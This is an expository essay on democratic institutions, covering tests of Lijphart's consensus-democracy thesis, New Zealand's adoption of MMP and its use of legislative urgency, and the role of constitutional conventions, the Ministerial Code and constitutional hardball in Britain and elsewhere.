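Culture may explain both a country's institutions and its outcomes. A society in which people already trust each other and like to compromise may end up with coalitions, low corruption and generous welfare, without the coalitions causing the rest. Nordic countries have the top scores on several of Lijphart's measures, including government effectiveness and women's representation. His two controls cannot rule out this explanation. They deal better with wealth, but a single development index may not capture all the differences between Jamaica and Sweden, and 36 countries are too few to add many more controls.

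In *Patterns of democracy reconsidered*, Giuliani tried to allow for this self-selection. He first estimated how likely each country was to have consensus institutions, given any British heritage and the divisions in its society, and then compared outcomes. Consensus democracies still scored 0.53 points higher on government effectiveness. Among the majoritarian countries, though, those with more consensus features scored lower, and Giuliani concludes that a country should adopt consensus institutions fully or not at all. A sample of 36 countries split into two groups is small for such a broad conclusion.

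His other test weakens Lijphart's case more. Critics had long argued that corporatism, in which unions and employers' federations bargain with the government, has little to do with elections or cabinets and does not belong in the executives-parties index. Giuliani separated corporatism from the other four variables in Lijphart's own data. For government effectiveness, the coefficient for those four fell from 0.12 to −0.06, while corporatism had a coefficient of 0.23. The results for corruption, the rule of law and the Economist's democracy index changed in much the same way. On these measures, the benefit seems to be associated with how interest groups bargain, not with coalitions or proportional elections.

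For inflation, by contrast, the coefficient for the four remaining variables barely changed, from −1.49 to −1.42, but it became much less certain. This can happen when a small sample makes it hard to separate the effects of two closely related variables, so it does not show that the effect has gone. Giuliani also acknowledges that five other measures of corporatism gave very different results.

Several of the outcome measures are doubtful too. The governance scores combine the judgments of experts, who may all think well of the same countries. The democracy index counts women's representation in parliament, which Lijphart also lists as a separate success. Among the institutional measures, he based executive dominance over the legislature partly on how long cabinets last, and admitted that he was not entirely satisfied with this measure.

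Other researchers doubt that the two dimensions exist outside his data. *Rethinking Consensus vs. Majoritarian Democracy* replaces his indicators with similar ones, mostly from V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings of democracies. It finds three or four dimensions instead of two, and they change with the countries in the sample. *Arend Lijphart's dimensions of democracy* (2003) argues that most variables on the executives-parties dimension are results of politics that no constitution can set directly. A country can adopt proportional representation, but it cannot make its voters support several parties. Malta elects its parliament proportionally and, as Lijphart notes, still has an almost pure two-party system.

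### Later tests

Bernauer and colleagues studied 33 fairly rich democracies, which reduces the problem of comparing very different societies. They measured institutions in 1997–2002 and the quality of democracy in 2002–2007, so that the supposed cause came first. They also removed Gallagher's index from their measure of representation, because proportional systems would otherwise score well by definition. Countries like Sweden, with proportional elections and a unitary state, had the best representation. The types of democracy differed little in participation, transparency or the government's ability to carry out policy.

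A larger study, *Power diffusion and democracy*, covers 61 democracies from 1990 to 2015 and supports Lijphart's finding that proportional power-sharing goes with lower income inequality. The University of Bern's summary of the study, *Shared power, more satisfied people*, also reports a link between power-sharing and public satisfaction. The study contradicts Lijphart on voter turnout, which was higher where the government held more concentrated power.

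The newest test, Bernauer and Vatter's *Power concentration and power diffusion*, extends the data to 2022. They find that the variables for elections, parties and cabinets are still correlated, and that democracies have on average moved towards more proportional power-sharing. This supports a version of Lijphart's executives-parties dimension, though they use four dimensions in all, adding presidentialism and direct democracy. They did not retest whether power-sharing improves performance.

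Across these studies, the claim that consensus democracies represent people better has held up best. The evidence that either type of democracy governs better is weak. Bernauer and Vatter mention a criticism by the political scientist Manfred Schmidt that majoritarian governments can change course faster in a sudden crisis. Averages over twenty or thirty years would not show this.

This evidence does not settle whether concentrated power puts democracy itself at risk. In Gultasli's interview *Professor Arend Lijphart*, Lijphart discusses why authoritarian populism so often does well in systems that concentrate power. His study of 36 countries cannot test that connection, because he chose only long-established democracies. A study of which institutions protect democracy would also have to include countries where democracy broke down.

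### The case for clear responsibility

Defenders of majoritarian democracy also argue that it makes governments more accountable. When one party governs alone, voters know whom to blame and can vote it out. Coalition partners can blame each other, and a party that loses votes may still return to office through bargaining.

Some of Lijphart's own evidence supports this argument. He reports that no election or cabinet crisis in Luxembourg, the Netherlands or Switzerland replaced all the governing parties at once between the late 1940s and 2010. He uses these countries to show that a democracy can be stable without complete changes of government. He is right, but a Swiss voter who wanted all the governing parties out had little hope of removing them.

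Lijphart accepts that responsibility is clear where two parties win nearly all the votes, as in Barbados. But he argues that a government can stay in power where third parties are strong, even though most people voted against it. Labour did so in 2005, when 64.8% of voters chose other parties, and he says the same of every British government re-elected since 1945. He adds that cabinets change more often in consensus democracies. This second argument is less convincing, because a new coalition may keep the party that most voters wanted to remove.

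The 2024 election supports both sides. Voters were able to punish the Conservatives for their record in government. The party lost 244 seats and left office at once. In a proportional system, its 23.7% of the vote would have given it about 154 seats instead of 121, and perhaps a chance to bargain for a place in a coalition. But Labour won nearly two-thirds of the seats, a majority that left it with few formal vetoes to face, although 66.3% of voters had chosen someone else, a larger share than in 2005.

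Removing a government also depends on its opponents uniting behind an alternative. With votes spread over nearly five effective parties, a governing party could keep its majority with the support of only a third of the country, if the other parties split the remaining votes evenly enough.

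## New Zealand's single chamber and its turn to proportional representation

New Zealand began electing its parliament by proportional representation in 1996 and left most of its other institutions alone, so it can be compared before and after the change, whereas Lijphart compared different countries. Until then it had even fewer restraints on government than Britain, and first past the post nearly always gave one party control. The change is the nearest thing to an experiment in adding restraint to a low-veto democracy, although it involves only one country, and other things changed there too.

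### The lost upper house and "Unbridled Power"

New Zealand once had an upper house, the Legislative Council, whose members the government appointed. It rarely criticised the bills it received, and by the 1940s many people thought it obsolete. In 1950 the prime minister, Sidney Holland of the centre-right National Party, appointed new members to vote for its abolition. They became known as the "suicide squad", and the Council met for the last time that December.

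The lack of a second chamber became a bigger issue under Robert Muldoon, a National prime minister from 1975 to 1984 who was also his own finance minister. In February 1980 he answered critics who said the country was heading for dictatorship. Worthington reported in *Mr Muldoon defines executive role* that, by Muldoon's account, a cabinet facing an emergency could draft a law, get its own MPs' approval and "force it through in a single sitting". Muldoon thought this power was safe because a New Zealand parliament lasts only three years, so voters could punish a government before they forgot what it had done. But he had also suggested that people could barely remember the political issues of a year earlier. Worthington added that Muldoon's argument ignored the quality of laws made in such a hurry.

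Geoffrey Palmer, a law lecturer, had already argued in his book *Unbridled Power?* (1979) that the cabinet dominated Parliament and met few checks, which made New Zealand "the fastest law-maker in the west". His diagnosis was close to Hailsham's, but his remedies were more modest. Salient's *Unbridled Power?* (1979), a student newspaper's review of the book, lists the main ones. Palmer wanted to strengthen select committees, the small groups of MPs that examine bills in detail, and to send every bill except money bills to one. He also wanted 50% more MPs, with some of them elected by proportional representation.

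### Rapid reform and the vote for MMP

Palmer became deputy prime minister when Labour won the 1984 election. The next year the House of Representatives adopted his rule on sending bills to select committees, and the government set up a Royal Commission to examine the electoral system.

The same government also showed how quickly a single-party majority could act. Its finance minister, Roger Douglas, floated the currency, removed farm subsidies and began selling state companies. Palmer said in The Spinoff's *Geoffrey Palmer on rapid reforms* (2024) that he had not been comfortable with Douglas's approach of "crashing through". Voters who disliked the programme helped remove the government in 1990, but the winning party, National, continued many of the reforms and cut welfare benefits.

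Under first past the post, Labour won more votes than National in 1978 and 1981 but lost both elections. In 1981 a third party, Social Credit, won almost 21% of the vote but only two seats, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *How did New Zealand get proportional representation?*. In 1986 the Royal Commission recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) and said voters should decide in a binding referendum.

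Neither main party wanted a proportional system. But *Why did New Zealand change to MMP?* reports that a leader of the Electoral Reform Coalition, a pressure group, got Prime Minister David Lange to promise a referendum during a live television debate in the 1987 campaign. Palmer says that Lange had misread his notes. National then also offered a referendum, and held one after it won power.

The first vote, in 1992, was not binding. Turnout was 55.2%, but 84.7% of those who voted wanted a new system and 70.5% chose MMP from the four alternatives, according to *The 1992 referendum* in Te Ara, the national encyclopedia. In the binding vote, held with the 1993 general election, turnout was 85% and MMP beat first past the post by 53.9% to 46.1%. New Zealand held its first MMP election in 1996, and in 2011 voters chose to keep the system by 57.8% to 42.2%.

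### How MMP allocates seats

Each voter has one vote for a party and one for a candidate in the local district, which New Zealanders call an electorate. The party vote determines how many of the usual 120 seats each party earns, as long as the party wins at least 5% of the party vote or one electorate. Candidates who win electorates take their seats first, and candidates from the party's list fill the rest. A party that earns 36 seats and wins 20 electorates gets 16 list seats.

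If a party wins more electorates than the seats its party vote entitles it to, it keeps them all and Parliament grows. The extra seats are called an overhang. The November 2026 election produced ten, and their most important effect was on who could form a government. The table uses the final results in MacManus (2026), *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*.

| Party | Seats earned by party vote | Overhang | Total seats |
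|---|---|---|---|
| National | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Labour | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Green | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| ACT | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| New Zealand First | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Te Pāti Māori | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 120 | 10 | 130 |

Without the overhang, Labour, the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and the centrist Opportunity Party would have had 61 of 120 seats, a majority of two. With it, they had 65 of 130, one short of a majority. The governing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First also had 65, but it could reach 72 by adding Opportunity. The extra seats took away Opportunity's chance to choose between two governments.

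Te Pāti Māori, a party that represents Māori interests, had sought an overhang by asking its supporters to give their party votes elsewhere. Its share of the party vote fell from 3.1% in 2023 to 0.6%. *Two overhangs, but for different reasons* (Farrar, 2026) attributes National's overhang to its strong results in the electorates. Forty-six academics and commentators have asked for a select committee inquiry, but *In defence of MMP* (Peoples, 2026) replies that voters have two votes so that they can use them differently. That is a fair defence of what voters did, but if more parties copied Te Pāti Māori, the party vote would no longer decide each party's share of Parliament, which is the role the Royal Commission intended for it.

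Even so, the result was far more proportional than Britain's in 2024. National's share of seats was 2.4 percentage points above its share of the party vote, compared with a gap of 29.5 points for Labour in Britain.

### Bargaining with smaller parties

Only one MMP election has given a single party a majority. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Jacinda Ardern's Labour Party won half the party vote and 65 of the 120 seats. Other governments since 1996 have needed votes from at least one other party, either in a coalition or through an agreement to support a minority government.

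Muldoon had opposed proportional representation partly because a small coalition partner could win favours beyond its electoral support by threatening to bring down the government. The coalition that took office in 2023 gives his argument some support. ACT, a small free-market party, got National to support introducing a bill to define the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The bill drew 295,670 written submissions, the most for any bill, according to *Parliament's year in numbers* (2025), a report by the public broadcaster RNZ. ACT's coalition partners, National and New Zealand First, then voted the bill down.

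The final count in 2026 left the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, with a harder negotiation. During the campaign he had repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity, but he dropped that position once he needed its seats. Chapman (2026), in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*, notes that the policies of ACT, New Zealand First and Opportunity contradict each other in several places. The 2023 talks took three weeks from the final result, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year. At the start of December Luxon was still caretaker prime minister, and Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, had not ruled out another election.

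### Urgency before and after MMP

A new government needs partners, but once it has a majority it can still pass laws very quickly. Normally, the House sends a bill to a select committee after its first reading. The committee usually has six months to take public submissions, hold public hearings and recommend amendments. This scrutiny partly makes up for the lack of an upper house, and under MMP the government does not always have a majority on the committee.

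Public pressure at this stage can influence a bill. The Fast-track Approvals Bill of 2024 would have let three ministers give final approval to large projects and exempt them from environmental and other checks. It attracted more than 25,000 submissions, and the government later gave the final decision to expert panels.

Ministers can shorten the process by asking the House for urgency, which needs only a simple majority. Urgency removes the waiting periods between stages and lets the House sit for longer. If one motion covers the first and second readings, the bill skips the select committee. *'Urgent' Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives* (McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee, 2012) counted how often governments used urgency.

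| Parliament | Government | Bills given urgency at any stage | Bills that skipped committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–90 | Labour majority | 71.8% | 33 in both parliaments together |
| 1990–93 | National majority | 59.0% | (counted above) |
| 1993–96 | National; needed partners from midway | 20.8% | 0 |
| 1996–99 | National-led | 55.3% | 20 |
| 1999–2002 | Labour-led | 39.8% | 7 |
| 2002–05 | Labour-led | 36.1% | 4 |
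| 2005–08 | Labour-led | 27.7% | 4 |
| 2008–10 (part of term) | National-led | 35.5% | 20 |

The number of bills that skipped committee fell from an average of 5.5 a year under the two single-party majorities to about four a year after 1996. MMP cannot explain all of this drop, because governments used urgency least in the last parliament elected under first past the post, when National lost its majority midway through the term. Urgency then rose sharply in the first MMP parliament. MMP also did not clearly reduce the amount of legislation, since governments introduced 262 bills in 1987–90 and 273 in 1996–99.

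The attitude of the smaller parties seems to matter more. McLeay and colleagues found that parties such as the Greens could prevent an urgency motion by objecting privately before it reached the House. In December 2008 National had only 58 of 122 seats, but with the support of other partners it won a vote the day after Parliament opened to rush through bills on tax, employment, bail, education and sentencing. The researchers found no good reason for haste, such as a mistake to correct or an external deadline, for 27 of the 55 bills that skipped committee between 1996 and 2010. One of these bills replaced the elected members of Canterbury's regional council with commissioners.

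### The return of urgency

After winning a majority in 2020, Labour could rush bills through parliament without another party's consent. In the majority's first 940 days, 15.5% of the bills that became law went through all their stages at once, according to RNZ's *Concern as number of laws rushed through parliament surges*. In the previous four parliaments, the figure was between 3.1% and 10%. Covid laws were the main cause, so it is hard to tell how much the single-party majority contributed.

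The three-party coalition that followed reached 17.4% without a pandemic. On a Tuesday morning in May 2025, ministers announced a law making it harder to bring pay equity claims, which seek equal pay for work of equal value. They introduced the bill a few hours later, and Parliament passed it by Wednesday evening, according to 1News' *Urgency under scrutiny as pay equity changes rushed through* (2025). That December the government also used urgency to weaken the country's methane target without public submissions.

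Whether this was a record depends on which bills one counts. Transparency International New Zealand's *Faster is not better*, which leaves out financial bills and some other special cases, finds that 31 bills skipped public consultation in each of the last two parliaments. That was 17% of the bills passed under Labour and 20% of those passed under the coalition by June 2026. If the count includes bills that only had extra sitting hours, the share affected by urgency fell from 70% under Labour to 59% under the coalition.

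Louise Upston, the minister who managed the government's business in the House, said the government had never used urgency to avoid scrutiny. Apart from Budget-related bills and those passed in its first 100 days, she said, only ten bills had skipped committee. But the government chose the 100-day deadline itself. An election win gives a government good reason to start work quickly, but its bills may still contain mistakes that a committee could find.

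Opposition MPs can slow proceedings under urgency by speaking at length. During one sitting in May 2025, the government had to reorder its bills and in effect drop one, according to RNZ (2025). But the opposition could not stop a united coalition from passing the pay equity law.

### What MMP left unchanged

MMP added no second chamber, codified constitution or judicial power to strike down Acts. Even the Bill of Rights Act 1990, which Palmer helped to create, is an ordinary statute. A few electoral rules have more protection. For instance, changing the three-year term requires the support of 75% of MPs or a majority in a referendum. But a simple majority of MPs could lawfully repeal the section imposing this requirement, so the protection depends partly on convention. Lord Paget had raised the same difficulty about protecting the House of Lords.

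Palmer has long argued for a written constitution, but does not want a second chamber. Wilkinson (2016), in *No need for a constitution*, objects that an earlier draft would have given the High Court "massive discretionary power", because anyone could have asked it to block a law or government action as unconstitutional. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties makes a narrower proposal, which would require 70% of MPs to approve urgency. This would usually let the opposition block urgency without giving judges a veto over policy. It could also delay the response to a real emergency if the opposition refused its approval.

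The Regulatory Standards Act 2025, another ACT policy, relies on disclosure instead. It sets out principles for good law-making and requires the people proposing new laws to assess whether those laws comply. Parliament can still pass a bill that does not comply. The Act may make ministers explain themselves more often, but critics think its principles give too much weight to property rights and too little to the Treaty of Waitangi.

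Another bill introduced in 2025 proposed allowing four-year terms if voters agreed in a referendum. The original version gave a government the extra year only if opposition parties received a larger share of select committee seats. Palmer has also said a four-year term could be considered alongside more safeguards. Trading a longer term for stronger committees would be reasonable if governments could not use urgency to avoid them. Otherwise, the longer term would weaken the one check that even Muldoon considered essential.

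## Constitutional conventions and the reliance on "good chaps"

New Zealand's three-year term, royal assent in Britain and the Lords' treatment of manifesto bills all depend at least partly on convention. A democracy with few formal veto points relies on conventions far more than one where a court or a second chamber can block legislation.

### Dicey's distinction and Jennings's test

A. V. Dicey, an Oxford law professor, drew the standard distinction between law and convention in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). Laws are the rules that courts enforce, whether they come from statutes or from judges' past decisions. Conventions are the other understandings and habits that govern how officeholders use their legal powers. A convention can be written down without becoming law, as many are in the Cabinet Manual, a government handbook first published in 2011.

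Dicey thought conventions were binding because a government that broke one would soon have to break the law as well. If ministers did not summon Parliament for over a year, for example, the annual Acts that authorised some taxes and army discipline would lapse. But this explains only a few conventions. A prime minister who governed from the House of Lords would break a convention without having to break the law. Ivor Jennings, a later constitutional lawyer, argued that politicians obey conventions because of the political difficulties that follow if they do not.

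Jennings also proposed a test for whether a convention exists, in *The Law and the Constitution* (1933). It has three questions:

- What are the precedents?
- Did the people involved believe that a rule bound them?
- Is there a reason for the rule?

He thought a single precedent might be enough to establish a convention if there was a good reason for it, but that a long series of precedents without a good reason would usually show only a habit.

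By convention, the prime minister must sit in the Commons. The precedents are strong, because nobody has governed from the Lords since Lord Salisbury retired in 1902. Lord Home gave up his earldom within days of becoming prime minister in 1963 and then won a by-election. Hailsham, who had wanted the job, also gave up his peerage that year. Burnham won his by-election before he took office in July 2026, when The Irish Times' *Andy Burnham wastes no time in purging his government of Starmer allies* (2026) reported his first appointments.

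The evidence that politicians believed the convention bound them is more mixed. In 1940 Lord Halifax, the other candidate to replace Neville Chamberlain, argued that a peer could not lead effectively from outside the Commons. Home's decision to give up his peerage is also hard to explain unless he thought he had no choice. Burnham's by-election is weaker evidence, because Labour's own rules require its leader to be an MP. But the reason for the convention is clear. A prime minister should answer in person to the House that can remove the government. The convention passes the test, although its limits are vague, since Home remained prime minister during the roughly two weeks when he belonged to neither House.

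### The "good chap" theory

The historian Peter Hennessy popularised the "good chap" theory of government. As Prospect explains it, the theory holds that the letter of the rules matters less than having people in charge who understand their spirit. The idea is much older. William Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, wrote in the 1870s that the British constitution presumes "the good sense and the good faith of those who work it". Petley connects Hennessy's theory with the writer Sidney Low's description of politicians as working within "tacit understandings".

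Hennessy used to believe that conventions would recover after a government had stretched them, but the disputes that followed the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union made him less sure. In *Good Chaps No More?* (2019), Blick and Hennessy argue that these disputes affected nearly every part of the system, from the cabinet and the civil service to the courts and the monarchy. Their central claim is that if people can no longer take decent behaviour by senior politicians for granted, they cannot take constitutional principles for granted either, because little else protects those principles.

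Blick and Hennessy proposed a process that could win agreement across parties, and did not offer a finished constitution themselves. One option was a conference chaired by the Speaker of the Commons, like the one that led to votes for many women in 1918. They also suggested a royal commission, a special parliamentary committee and a citizens' convention with randomly chosen members. The Conservatives promised a constitutional commission in their 2019 manifesto but never set one up after they were re-elected.

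Hennessy has since become gloomier. In Parallel Parliament's *Queen's Speech Debate* (2020), he told the Lords that Johnson's attempt to suspend Parliament may have "sung the requiem" for the "good chaps" theory. Public Law for Everyone's *Could it happen here?* (2025) reviews a later book in which he and Blick imagine a "limpet" prime minister who will not leave office. They doubt that the constitution could cope unless the King dismissed the prime minister, which would put the monarchy at great risk.

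The theory makes past politicians sound better behaved than they were. In December 1956 Anthony Eden told the Commons that his government had not known in advance that Israel would attack Egypt, though it had secretly agreed the plan with Israel and France. In *The UK constitution under pressure* (Public Law for Everyone, 2020), Mark Elliott, a Cambridge law professor, accepts that civility between politicians has always risen and fallen, but asks whether the recent decline is larger than usual.

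The "good chaps" theory also does not separate good character from fear of the consequences. A politician who respects a convention and one who is merely afraid to break it behave the same way until breaking it becomes safe. If fear is the main reason politicians follow conventions, whether the penalties have weakened matters more than whether politicians have become worse people.

### What happens to politicians who break conventions

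The first penalty for breaking a convention is usually embarrassment. By custom, governments leave MPs free to decide how to discipline other MPs. In November 2021 Johnson's government instead ordered its MPs to vote to delay the suspension of Owen Paterson, a Conservative who had lobbied for companies that paid him, and to review the disciplinary system. It won the vote, but the press and many of its own MPs were so hostile that it abandoned the plan the next day.

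Resignation can enforce a convention in two ways. Ministers who cannot publicly defend a cabinet decision have to resign, as Robin Cook did over the Iraq war in 2003. Ministers can also resign to put pressure on their leader, since a prime minister can easily replace one minister but cannot run a government that nobody will join. In July 2022, more than 50 ministers and aides resigned within about two days, and Boris Johnson announced that he would step down.

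Parliament can also censure ministers. In December 2018 the Commons found Theresa May's government in contempt for withholding legal advice about leaving the EU, and ministers published the advice the next day. But May had no majority, and a government with a united majority could have defeated the motion. In June 2023 MPs voted by 354 to 7 to accept a committee's finding that Johnson had deliberately misled them, but by then he was no longer prime minister or an MP.

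These penalties depend heavily on the governing party. Its MPs have some reason to apply them even to their own leader, since they may lose their seats and will one day need the same restraint from their opponents. But they do not punish every kind of breach equally. Rycroft argues in *Not by design* that Johnson fell mainly because he had failed to meet the ethical standards of his office. His party showed little interest in undoing his constitutional changes. A bill that would have broken Britain's commitments to the EU on Northern Ireland passed the Commons despite his resignation.

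Rycroft was the lead civil servant on constitutional policy for seven years. In that time, he writes, the heads of the government departments never met to discuss the constitution as a whole. A gradual loss of constitutional restraint is harder for voters and MPs to understand than a scandal about parties or money, because it has no obvious victim. Nobody in government has the job of noticing it either.

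### The Ministerial Code

Codes are meant to make the penalties more predictable. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should avoid conflicts of interest, treat officials with respect and give Parliament truthful information. Any minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign. The code has no basis in statute, unlike the Civil Service Code, which governs officials. Transparency International UK notes that each prime minister issues a version by convention. The publication history of the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (2010) lists nine updates between 2015 and June 2026, none of which needed a vote in Parliament.

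Under the UK government's *Ministerial Code*, the prime minister is "the ultimate judge" of both the standards expected of ministers and the penalties for breaching them. The prime minister also appoints the Independent Adviser, who investigates possible breaches and gives advice.

Johnson showed that a prime minister could disregard that advice. In November 2020 his adviser, Sir Alex Allan, found that the home secretary, Priti Patel, had breached the code through behaviour towards officials that amounted to bullying, even if unintentionally. Johnson decided that she had not breached the code and kept her in post, and Allan resigned. A civil servants' union took Johnson to the High Court, which agreed to examine whether he had misunderstood the code's ban on bullying but ruled in 2021 that he had not.

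At that time, the adviser could not start an investigation unless the prime minister referred a case. In a letter quoted by Local Government Lawyer, Lord Evans, who then chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, wrote that governments of both parties had wanted this restriction because people expected any minister who broke the code to resign, so an adviser free to start investigations could in effect have sacked ministers. Lighter penalties would remove this difficulty, because a finding against a minister would no longer have to end in dismissal.

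In May 2022 Johnson introduced such penalties, including a public apology and temporary loss of salary. The UK government's *Revisions to the Ministerial Code and the role of the Independent Adviser* also let the adviser start an investigation after consulting the prime minister, who could still block it. Evans thought this was not independent enough. Less than three weeks later Allan's successor, Lord Geidt, resigned as well, saying the government had asked for his view on a measure that risked a deliberate breach of the code. The post stayed empty until Sunak appointed Sir Laurie Magnus that December.

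Keir Starmer, who became prime minister in July 2024, removed the prime minister's power to block investigations in a new code that November. Under the UK government's *Terms of reference for the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards*, as revised in October 2025, the adviser only has to notify the prime minister in writing before starting an investigation. He may recommend a penalty and can require the publication of his advice. A prime minister can still keep a minister whom the adviser has found at fault, as Johnson kept Patel, but can no longer keep the finding secret. Under the 2025 code, ministers who leave over a serious breach are also expected to give up their severance pay.

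Magnus gave written advice on four cases in the year to March 2026, according to the annual report of the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026):

| Minister | Subject | How the case reached Magnus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Rayner, deputy prime minister | Property and tax affairs | She referred herself | Resigned on the day he advised |
| Rachel Reeves, chancellor | Letting her home without the required licence | Starmer asked for advice | Apologised and stayed |
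| Keir Starmer, prime minister | Approving an appointment after agreeing to stay out of football regulation | He wrote to Magnus | Expressed regret |
| Josh Simons, junior minister | Allegations about his conduct | Starmer referred him after officials had established the facts | Resigned the day after he advised |

The speed of the two resignations suggests that the adviser's findings now carry weight. He did not use his new power to investigate to open any of the four cases, although ministers may be more willing to come forward because he has it. Magnus also received requests to examine what Starmer had said about appointing Lord Mandelson as ambassador to the United States, but saw no basis for an investigation. If he had investigated and found a breach, Starmer would have had to judge his own case.

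The harder test will come when a prime minister wants to protect a minister and is willing to accept bad headlines. The adviser's role still has no basis in law, as the Institute for Government points out, so a prime minister could remove the adviser's new powers after merely consulting him. Northern Ireland's standards commissioner has a firmer position because the assembly makes the appointment and the commissioner can investigate ministers without their leader's agreement.

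In July 2026 Burnham inherited Starmer's system, including the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which had begun monitoring standards across the public sector in October 2025. A year later, in its *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards*, the Commission urged the government to speed up reform, including of lobbying rules. The first pressure on the prime minister again came from the press. Oborne (2026), in *Andy Burnham Is Facing His First Sleaze Test. Will He Pass?*, found no glaring impropriety in Burnham's first months, but described a row in early December over a meeting with Tony Blair and a change of course on Mandelson's peerage.

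### Why courts recognise conventions without enforcing them

Courts take notice of conventions. In 1975 the British government tried to stop the publication of diaries in which Richard Crossman, a former minister, had recorded cabinet discussions. The judge accepted that, by convention, ministers share responsibility for decisions, and that the law of confidence could protect their discussions. But he allowed publication because the events were about ten years old. He used the convention in applying a legal rule and did not enforce the convention itself.

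The fullest explanation of constitutional conventions comes from Canada. Until 1982 only the British Parliament could change the core of Canada's constitution, and it did so at the request of the Canadian Parliament. In 1980 Pierre Trudeau's federal government decided to ask for a charter of rights and a procedure for making future amendments within Canada. Eight of the ten provinces objected, and several asked the courts whether Trudeau needed their consent.

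In the *Patriation Reference* (1981), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven votes to two that the law did not require provincial consent to the proposed constitutional amendments, and by six to three that a convention did. The majority on the second question applied Jennings's test. It found that every earlier amendment changing the provinces' law-making powers had had the consent of the affected provinces, that politicians had treated this consent as necessary, and that the federal system was the reason for requiring it. The judges said that the convention required substantial provincial consent, but did not specify how many provinces had to agree.

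The same majority explained that courts could not enforce conventions, because politicians create them through their own conduct and many of them contradict the legal rules that judges have to apply. If a governor-general improperly refused assent to a bill, for example, the refusal would breach a convention, but a court still could not treat the bill as law, because enforcing the convention would mean overriding a legal rule.

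Trudeau could therefore have gone ahead lawfully, but he returned to negotiations, and in November 1981 every province except Quebec agreed to a revised plan. The court's ruling on the convention had no legal force, but it made acting alone much harder to defend. A court can make a convention politically harder to break by confirming that it exists.

The UK Supreme Court was more cautious in *Miller I* (2017), the case in which it held that ministers could not begin leaving the EU without an Act of Parliament. The Scottish and Welsh governments also relied on the Sewel convention, the rule about seeking the devolved legislatures' consent. Parliament had written the convention into the Scotland Act 2016, which gave the two governments a stronger argument than the Canadian provinces had.

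All eleven judges rejected it. They held that Parliament had only recognised a political convention, not made it a legal duty. They said judges were "neither the parents nor the guardians" of such conventions and could not rule on their scope. Rycroft describes this as falling back on undiluted parliamentary sovereignty. The Act's wording supports the judges, since it says only that Parliament "will not normally" legislate without consent, and deciding what counts as normal would have drawn them into a political dispute. But because they refused even to discuss the convention's scope, the devolved governments did not get the kind of statement that had helped the provinces. The following year, Westminster passed its main Act on leaving the EU although the Scottish Parliament had refused consent.

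### The case for and against writing conventions down

Supporters of codification say that people cannot reliably follow or enforce rules they have to infer from precedents. Before the 2010 election, officials published a draft chapter of the Cabinet Manual on what should happen if no party won a majority. When none did, the parties and the press could consult the chapter, which explained why Gordon Brown should stay in office until it was clear who could replace him. Rycroft considers the manual immensely valuable at such moments, though it has no special legal status. A written rule also helps newcomers to politics who have not absorbed the "tacit understandings" and makes it harder for a minister to pretend that no rule exists.

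Opponents reply that a written rule may work badly when circumstances change. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 let the Commons call an early election if two-thirds of all MPs agreed. In 2019 Johnson could not get his main policy through the Commons, and he failed three times to win the votes for an election. The two-thirds rule prolonged this deadlock until he got round it with a short Act that set an election date and needed only a simple majority.

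Governments can also use a convention's written exceptions to avoid its requirements. The Cabinet Manual records that the government accepts MPs should be able to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered air strikes on Syria without a debate, which she argued was necessary for speed and security. Her critics thought there had been time to recall Parliament, and the Manual's wording did not settle the dispute.

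A full written constitution enforced by courts would be harder to evade, but it faces the objection about judges' power that Wilkinson raised in New Zealand. A paper from the Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2023) examines how the existing system handled Brexit, the coronavirus pandemic and Johnson's premiership, and concludes that moving to constitutional supremacy would be "a significant mistake". Rycroft finds a written constitution more attractive in principle, but doubts that any government will have the courage or time to produce one. Sargeant and colleagues propose a middle course, with a new constitutional body and a separate category of constitutional Acts.

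The case for codification is strongest where a written rule gives someone a power to act. Parliament restated the Sewel convention in statute, but ministers remained as free to ignore it as before. The adviser's right to publish his findings appears only in a document that the prime minister controls, yet it limits what a prime minister can hide. Putting that right in an Act would be a modest reform, but a government would then at least need Parliament's approval to remove it.

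## Constitutional hardball and the loss of forbearance

Politicians sometimes break a convention deliberately because they expect to gain more than they lose. *Constitutional Hardball*, by the American legal scholar Mark Tushnet (2004), named this behaviour and defined it as conduct that is lawful "without much question" but at odds with understandings that people had taken for granted. Politicians who do this are "playing for keeps", because they think that losing would set their side back badly and perhaps permanently.

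*Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (Fishkin and Pozen, 2018) makes the definition more precise. A tactic counts as hardball if it violates or strains a constitutional convention for partisan ends, or if opponents can reasonably see it as an unusually aggressive or self-entrenching attempt to change what the constitution means. Insults and unpopular policies do not usually qualify, because they do not change the rules of politics.

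Forbearance, the opposite of hardball, means choosing not to use a legal power to its limit. The peers who let the Rwanda bill through showed forbearance, because they could have delayed it past an election. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt pair forbearance with a second norm, mutual toleration, in which rival parties accept each other as legitimate. They argue that the two norms support each other. A party that regards its opponents as a danger to the country has little reason to hold back, and its hardball then makes it look dangerous to them.

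### Whether one side plays harder

In March 2016 President Barack Obama nominated Merrick Garland to a vacant seat on the US Supreme Court, and the Republicans who controlled the Senate refused to hold a hearing. Donald Trump won that year's presidential election and nominated Neil Gorsuch instead. Democrats tried to stop Gorsuch with a filibuster, a procedure that lets a minority of senators block a vote. Republicans then changed the rules so that a simple majority could confirm a Supreme Court justice. Democrats had made the same change for other nominations in 2013.

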